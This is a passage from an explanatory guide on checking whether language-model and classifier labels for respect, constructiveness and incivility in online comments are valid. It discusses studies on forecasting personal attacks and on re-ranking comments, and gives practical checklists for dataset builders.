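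In *When Large Language Models Do Not Work*, Chen and Yu (2025) trained a graph neural network to detect toxicity, aggression and personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. This kind of program learns from links between items as well as from the items themselves. The network did better than 12 large language models and cost less to run. Chen and Yu credit the "structural context" of the comments, but their links connect comments with similar meanings, whether or not one replied to the other, so the links don't give the network information about the conversation that the language models lacked.

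Its training labels came from the same group of crowd workers as the test labels, so it could also learn labelling habits that no definition mentions. Mishra and colleagues found something similar with examples in prompts. On two datasets, they assigned each text the most common label among the most similar human-labelled texts, without using a language model. This achieved 74–93% of the improvement that the examples gave Mistral-7B. A small trained classifier can be the better choice for builders who are satisfied with their existing labels. Builders who want to change the definition need new labels or a model that has been shown to follow the new wording.

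### Checking and correcting a model's labels

1. Have people label a random sample of comments without seeing the model's answers. Include enough comments from every group you plan to compare, and keep part of the sample out of use while you improve the prompt.

2. Ask the model what the label means before showing it your definition. If its answer leaves out an important condition, state that condition explicitly or try another model.

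3. Label the same borderline comments with your definition, a paraphrase of it and a rival definition. If the rival changes hardly more labels than the paraphrase, the model is probably using its own idea of the concept. Run one prompt twice as well, to see how many labels change by chance.

4. Compare the model's errors across groups, such as dialects, political sides or subjects.

5. Choose the model and prompt before you test any hypothesis, and report the alternatives you tried.

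6. Use the human labels to correct the final estimates.

For the last step, suppose a news site wants to know whether comments about homelessness are less respectful than its other comments. A model labels every comment, and people label 250 from each group. All the figures are invented.

| Share labelled respectful | Comments about homelessness | Other comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model, all comments | 40% | 42% |
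| Model, sample only | 41% | 41% |
| People, same sample | 29% | 39% |
| Corrected estimate | 28% | 40% |

In the sample, the model overstated the share of respectful comments by 12 percentage points for comments about homelessness and by two points for the others. The larger error may have arisen because the model labeled courteous contempt like Paul's as respectful. Subtracting these errors from the first row gives the corrected estimates and widens the gap between the groups from two points to 12. If the model and the people disagreed on 16% of the sampled comments about homelessness and 10% of the others, the margin of error for that gap would be about six points either way.

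This correction treats the human labels as correct. If people who have been homeless read the comments differently from other annotators, the site would need a separate correction for each group's labels.

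## Testing whether the labels measure prosocial language

Correcting a model's labels to match people's labels helps only if people's labels measure the intended quality. Annotators could agree almost perfectly on "respect" because they all look for the word "thanks", and a model could learn to do the same. The label would have high agreement and accuracy but little construct validity.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain how social scientists look for this kind of error. They divide construct validity into seven aspects, and dataset builders can turn four of them into testable questions. The table applies these questions to a label for respect.

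| Question | Technical name | A good sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the label cover the whole construct? | Content validity | Annotators apply it to courteous disagreement as well as to thanks |
| Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | Convergent validity | Readers who have never seen the codebook also find these comments respectful |
| Does it differ from measures of other things? | Discriminant validity | Comments don't get the label just for being long |
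| Does it predict what the theory expects? | Predictive validity | Conversations that open respectfully end in fewer personal attacks |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so none of these tests gives a simple pass or fail. They also distinguish predictive validity from a classifier's accuracy on new texts. One of their examples is software that selects US patients for extra care by predicting the cost of their treatment, on the assumption that the neediest patients cost the most. But Black patients with the same needs had cost less because they had less access to care, so the software could predict cost accurately and still misjudge need. Only 18% of the patients one system selected were Black. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this framework to language models used as judges.

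### What the label covers

A single "prosocial" label covers many qualities, so some dataset builders use a separate label for each. In *Developing A Multilabel Corpus for the Quality Assessment of Online Political Talk*, Jaidka (2022) had crowd workers label 5,585 Twitter replies to members of the US Congress for six qualities: relevance to politics, constructiveness, justification, genuine questions, empathy and respect, and incivility.

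Even in a set of six labels, a label may not cover what its name suggests. A tweet counts as constructive if it checks a fact, looks for common ground or proposes a solution. One published example denies that undocumented immigrants can get food stamps and ends, "Stop lying, please." It meets the fact-checking condition, but anyone who expects constructive comments to calm a dispute would be surprised to see it labeled constructive. Another tweet, "I now know who I won't support", appears as an example of empathy and respect, although it seems to show neither.

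The workers found the labels difficult too. On average, two of them gave the same answer 64.2% of the time, and politely worded sarcasm made them unsure about empathy. Jaidka then trained and tested classifiers only on labels with at least 75% agreement, about 65% of the total, so the published accuracy describes the clearer cases. Some rows in the published counts are probably in the wrong order, because they list 4,689 tweets with a genuine question but only 953 relevant to politics, even though every tweet is a reply to a politician.

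### Agreement with other measures

Comparing a new label with an existing one is easy, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure nobody has properly validated gives "a false sense of security". Two toxicity classifiers trained on Civil Comments might well both mislabel "I am a gay man" as toxic. Human judgements of the quality being labelled are a better standard.

Yu and colleagues tested whether prosocial labels help measure how uncivil a conversation is. Two people read 240 pairs of Reddit conversations that had followed replies to hate speech and chose the more uncivil one in each pair, agreeing with a kappa of 0.84. The researchers then tried to reproduce these choices with different combinations of antisocial and prosocial labels. The best combination of antisocial labels reached a kappa of 0.67, and adding positiveness raised it to 0.68. Prosocial labels did poorly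 on their own.

The researchers conclude that counting both kinds of behaviour is worthwhile, but doing so classifies about one more pair correctly out of 240. They also chose the labels and their weights using the same pairs, which favours whichever combination happens to fit. On the other hand, the annotators were looking for incivility, which gave antisocial labels an advantage. When Bao and colleagues asked annotators to look for prosocial behaviour instead, compliments matched their choices better than the absence of toxicity did. A test of a prosocial label should therefore use judgements of prosocial behaviour.

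### Constructive and toxic at once

Existing toxicity scores would be a cheap but poor substitute for constructiveness labels, because the two labels were almost unrelated in the news comments studied by Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017). Crowd workers labelled 17.89% of the constructive comments as toxic, and 21.42% of the others. If half the comments were constructive, the correlation between the labels would be about −0.04. A site that hid every toxic comment would lose nearly a fifth of its constructive ones. *The SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus* (Kolhatkar, Wu and colleagues, 2019) provides comments with both labels, so other researchers can examine the overlap.

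Such a weak relation may or may not be a good sign, depending on the definition. Jigsaw's definition excludes disrespect, so comments that annotators call constructive should be much less toxic than others. If they weren't, annotators would probably be ignoring part of the definition. Dencker and colleagues' definition doesn't exclude hate, so they should expect a weaker relation.

Comment length is a more common problem. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* had planned to use Jigsaw's nuance classifier but dropped it because it mostly responded to comment length, which the paper attributes to poor training data. It also dropped the classifiers for "severe toxicity", which was nearly identical to ordinary toxicity, and profanity, which flagged too many constructive posts. Some link between length and quality is reasonable, since giving reasons takes space. Builders can test whether a classifier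 rewards length itself by padding comments with empty sentences and checking whether the scores rise.

### Forecasting personal attacks

Politeness theory suggests that conversations that open politely should end in fewer personal attacks, because courtesy protects people's face. Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested this in *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), using the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. They looked for conversations in which the first two comments were civil but one of the two writers later attacked someone.

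"Conversations Gone Awry" used Perspective to find conversations that might end in a personal attack, and kept the 14% that all three crowd workers judged to end in one. Other workers checked that these conversations had started civilly. The researchers then paired each conversation with one from the same page that had stayed civil, so that a program could not succeed just by learning which topics cause fights. This left 635 pairs. For each pair, the program received only the first comment and reply of both conversations and had to pick the one that would end in an attack, which guessing would get right half the time.

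| Information used | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Positive and negative words | 55.4% |
| All individual words | 56.7% |
| Politeness strategies | 60.5% |
| Perspective's toxicity scores | 60.5% |
| Politeness strategies and type of opening | 61.6% |
| Politeness strategies, type of opening and toxicity scores | 64.9% |
| People's own judgement (100 pairs) | 72.0% |

The individual markers mostly fit Brown and Levinson's theory. Greetings, thanks and hedges were more common at the start of conversations that stayed civil, while direct questions and sentences beginning with "you" were more common before attacks. The program was also right for 67.4% of the 282 pairs in which the attack came after the fourth comment, so it wasn't only detecting imminent attacks.

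Still, the forecasts were only moderately better than guessing. With 635 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so politeness strategies may not predict better than individual words. Adding toxicity scores improved the forecasts, which suggests that they contain information the politeness strategies don't. But the researchers had also used Perspective, the tool that produced those scores, to choose the conversations, so the toxicity result is hard to interpret.

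The study does not show that politeness prevents attacks, because editors who already dislike each other may both write less politely and be more likely to quarrel. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method may have missed subtle attacks that Perspective doesn't detect, which would include politely worded contempt.

### Harder forecasts

Yu and colleagues tried to forecast how uncivil a conversation becomes after someone replies to hate speech. They used their combined score to sort 38,041 replies by the incivility that followed, labelling the top quarter high, the bottom quarter low and the rest medium. The antisocial and prosocial labels therefore define the outcome, which the models forecast from the text of the hateful post and the reply.

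The best model, a version of RoBERTa, had an average F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.35 for always predicting "medium" and at most 0.42 for GPT-4o. It did worst on conversations with low incivility, the kind a site would most want to encourage, with an F1 of about 0.23. The name "medium" is also misleading, since 92% of the replies in that group received no answer. Of 100 errors the researchers examined, 26 involved rhetorical questions and 18 involved irony or sarcasm. In another 13, the reply contained swear words but didn't lead to further incivility, so a site that hid every reply like Dana's "Bullshit" would lose some harmless ones.

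*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on a task closer to a moderator's work. The models followed one conversation at a time, rather than choosing between two, and updated their forecast after every comment. The most accurate, Gemma2 9B, was right for 69.2% of Wikipedia conversations and 71.0% of those from r/changemyview, but it wrongly flagged more than a third of the conversations that stayed civil.

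Those false alarms would matter more on a real site. Half the test conversations went wrong. If only 50 in 1,000 did on a real site, the model would catch 38 of them and wrongly flag about 325 others, at the rates measured on r/changemyview, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

Other researchers have changed the models' input. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, had a language model write several continuations of a conversation and based the forecast on how most of them ended. They report better results than earlier methods on English data. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) forecasts trouble on GitHub from summaries of how a discussion has developed.

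None of this later work shows that politeness labels are valid, because the models can use anything in the text. A better test would be to add the labels to a strong model and see whether its forecasts improve.

### Do readers benefit?

Jacobs and Wallach also treat the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. A site that ranks comments by a prosocial label needs to know how the ranking affects its readers.

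For *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, Jigsaw researchers showed 460 US news readers ten comments on a restaurant guide and ten on a political opinion piece. Each reader saw either comments in the newspaper's order or those ranked highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. The table gives average ratings for the political article. All the differences from the newspaper's order are statistically significant.

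| Readers' rating | Newspaper's order | Constructiveness | Curiosity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A newcomer would get hostile replies (1–5) | 4.53 | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Informative (1–4) | 2.13 | 2.69 | 2.65 |
| Trustworthy (1–4) | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.33 |
| Interesting (1–4) | 2.21 | 2.63 | 2.59 |

The effect on trust is about half a standard deviation, which is large for a change in the order of comments. The evidence on respect is weaker than the title suggests. The paper calls the effect of curiosity significant but prints a p-value of 0.38, possibly a misprint for 0.038. Constructiveness made no significant difference. Neither ranking made readers more likely to say they would return, and some complained about the length of the constructive comments. Personal stories had no significant effect on ratings of the political comments.

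The results differed for the restaurant guide, where constructive comments and personal stories made the comment section seem more informative, but no ranking significantly improved any other rating. Its readers wanted recommendations from the comments, and some found questions unhelpful. Each ranking had only one set of ten comments per article, so a few unusually good or bad comments could also explain some of the differences.

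*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested real feeds for much longer. It used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US presidential election, and measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The paper compares this with a 2025 experiment on X, where moving polarising posts down people's feeds reduced the gap by 2.1 degrees. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that restored chronological order, had found no effect on polarisation.

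Moving bridging posts up did not significantly reduce polarisation by itself. An algorithm that also moved toxic and outraged posts down reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations. The difference between these two algorithms wasn't significant, so the experiment doesn't show that bridging labels are useless. It also provides little evidence that they are necessary, because adding news from reliable sources reduced polarisation about as much (0.044) without using these labels.

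The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly under the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes. The extension worked only on desktop computers. The researchers expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed and writers adapted to the new ranking, but their experiment could not test this.

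### Calm without dissent

A label can predict calm conversations because it is given to comments that nobody would argue with. "Well said", the only reply to Paul's defence of clearing the camp, is polite and unlikely to start a fight. A classifier that gave such comments high scores and objections low ones could predict calm very well. If a site ranked comments by these scores, it might become calmer as people who object stopped posting. Ruth, who lost her tent, could be among the first to leave. Opponents of civility rules fear this kind of exclusion.

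Hedged openings were more common in Wikipedia conversations that stayed civil, but *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) cites research in which constructive comments contained more disagreement and less hedging. Labelling hedging as prosocial might therefore favour people who avoid taking a position.

*I Beg to Differ* (2021) studied only conversations in which people disagree and found that hedging was still associated with constructive disagreement, so hedging is more than a sign that nobody objects. Greetings, however, were associated with *unconstructive* disagreement on average, the opposite of what one would expect from the Wikipedia pairs. Toxicity scores were no better than simple word counts at finding constructive disagreements, perhaps because comments that look toxic out of context can be part of a spirited discussion.

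Builders can also test for a bias against dissent with pairs of comments that differ only in the opinion expressed:

- "I see your point, Maria, and I would have left the camp alone."
- "I see your point, Maria, but I would have cleared the camp."

A comment that acknowledges a view its writer doesn't share should score at least as high for respect as a comment that agrees with that view. If the disagreeing comments consistently score lower, the label partly measures agreement. After a site starts using the label, it can track how many comments express disagreement and which people stop writing.

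These checks can show whether dissent has been lost, but not how much conflict a good conversation should contain. Even a successful result may be disputed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, people became warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own, and not everyone would call the second change prosocial.

### A checklist for published datasets

1. Find the exact definition that annotators used, then read at least 20 labelled comments, including borderline ones. Check that the label covers the comments you care about and that the examples fit the definition.

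2. Find out how many comments or labels the builders removed because annotators disagreed. Accuracy on what remains may not apply to your site.

3. Look for a comparison with human judgements of the same quality. Agreement with another classifier is weak evidence unless someone has validated that classifier too.

4. Compare scores for short and long comments, for agreement and disagreement, and for comments that mention different groups.

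5. If the builders report a forecast, compare it with guessing, with a toxicity score and with people's own forecasts. Then work out how many false alarms you would get if the outcome is rarer on your site.

6. If they report benefits for readers, check who took part, how long the test lasted and which outcomes did not change.

7. Have people label 100 comments from your own site without seeing the classifier's scores, and examine every large difference. Good results on Wikipedia or Reddit may not carry over.
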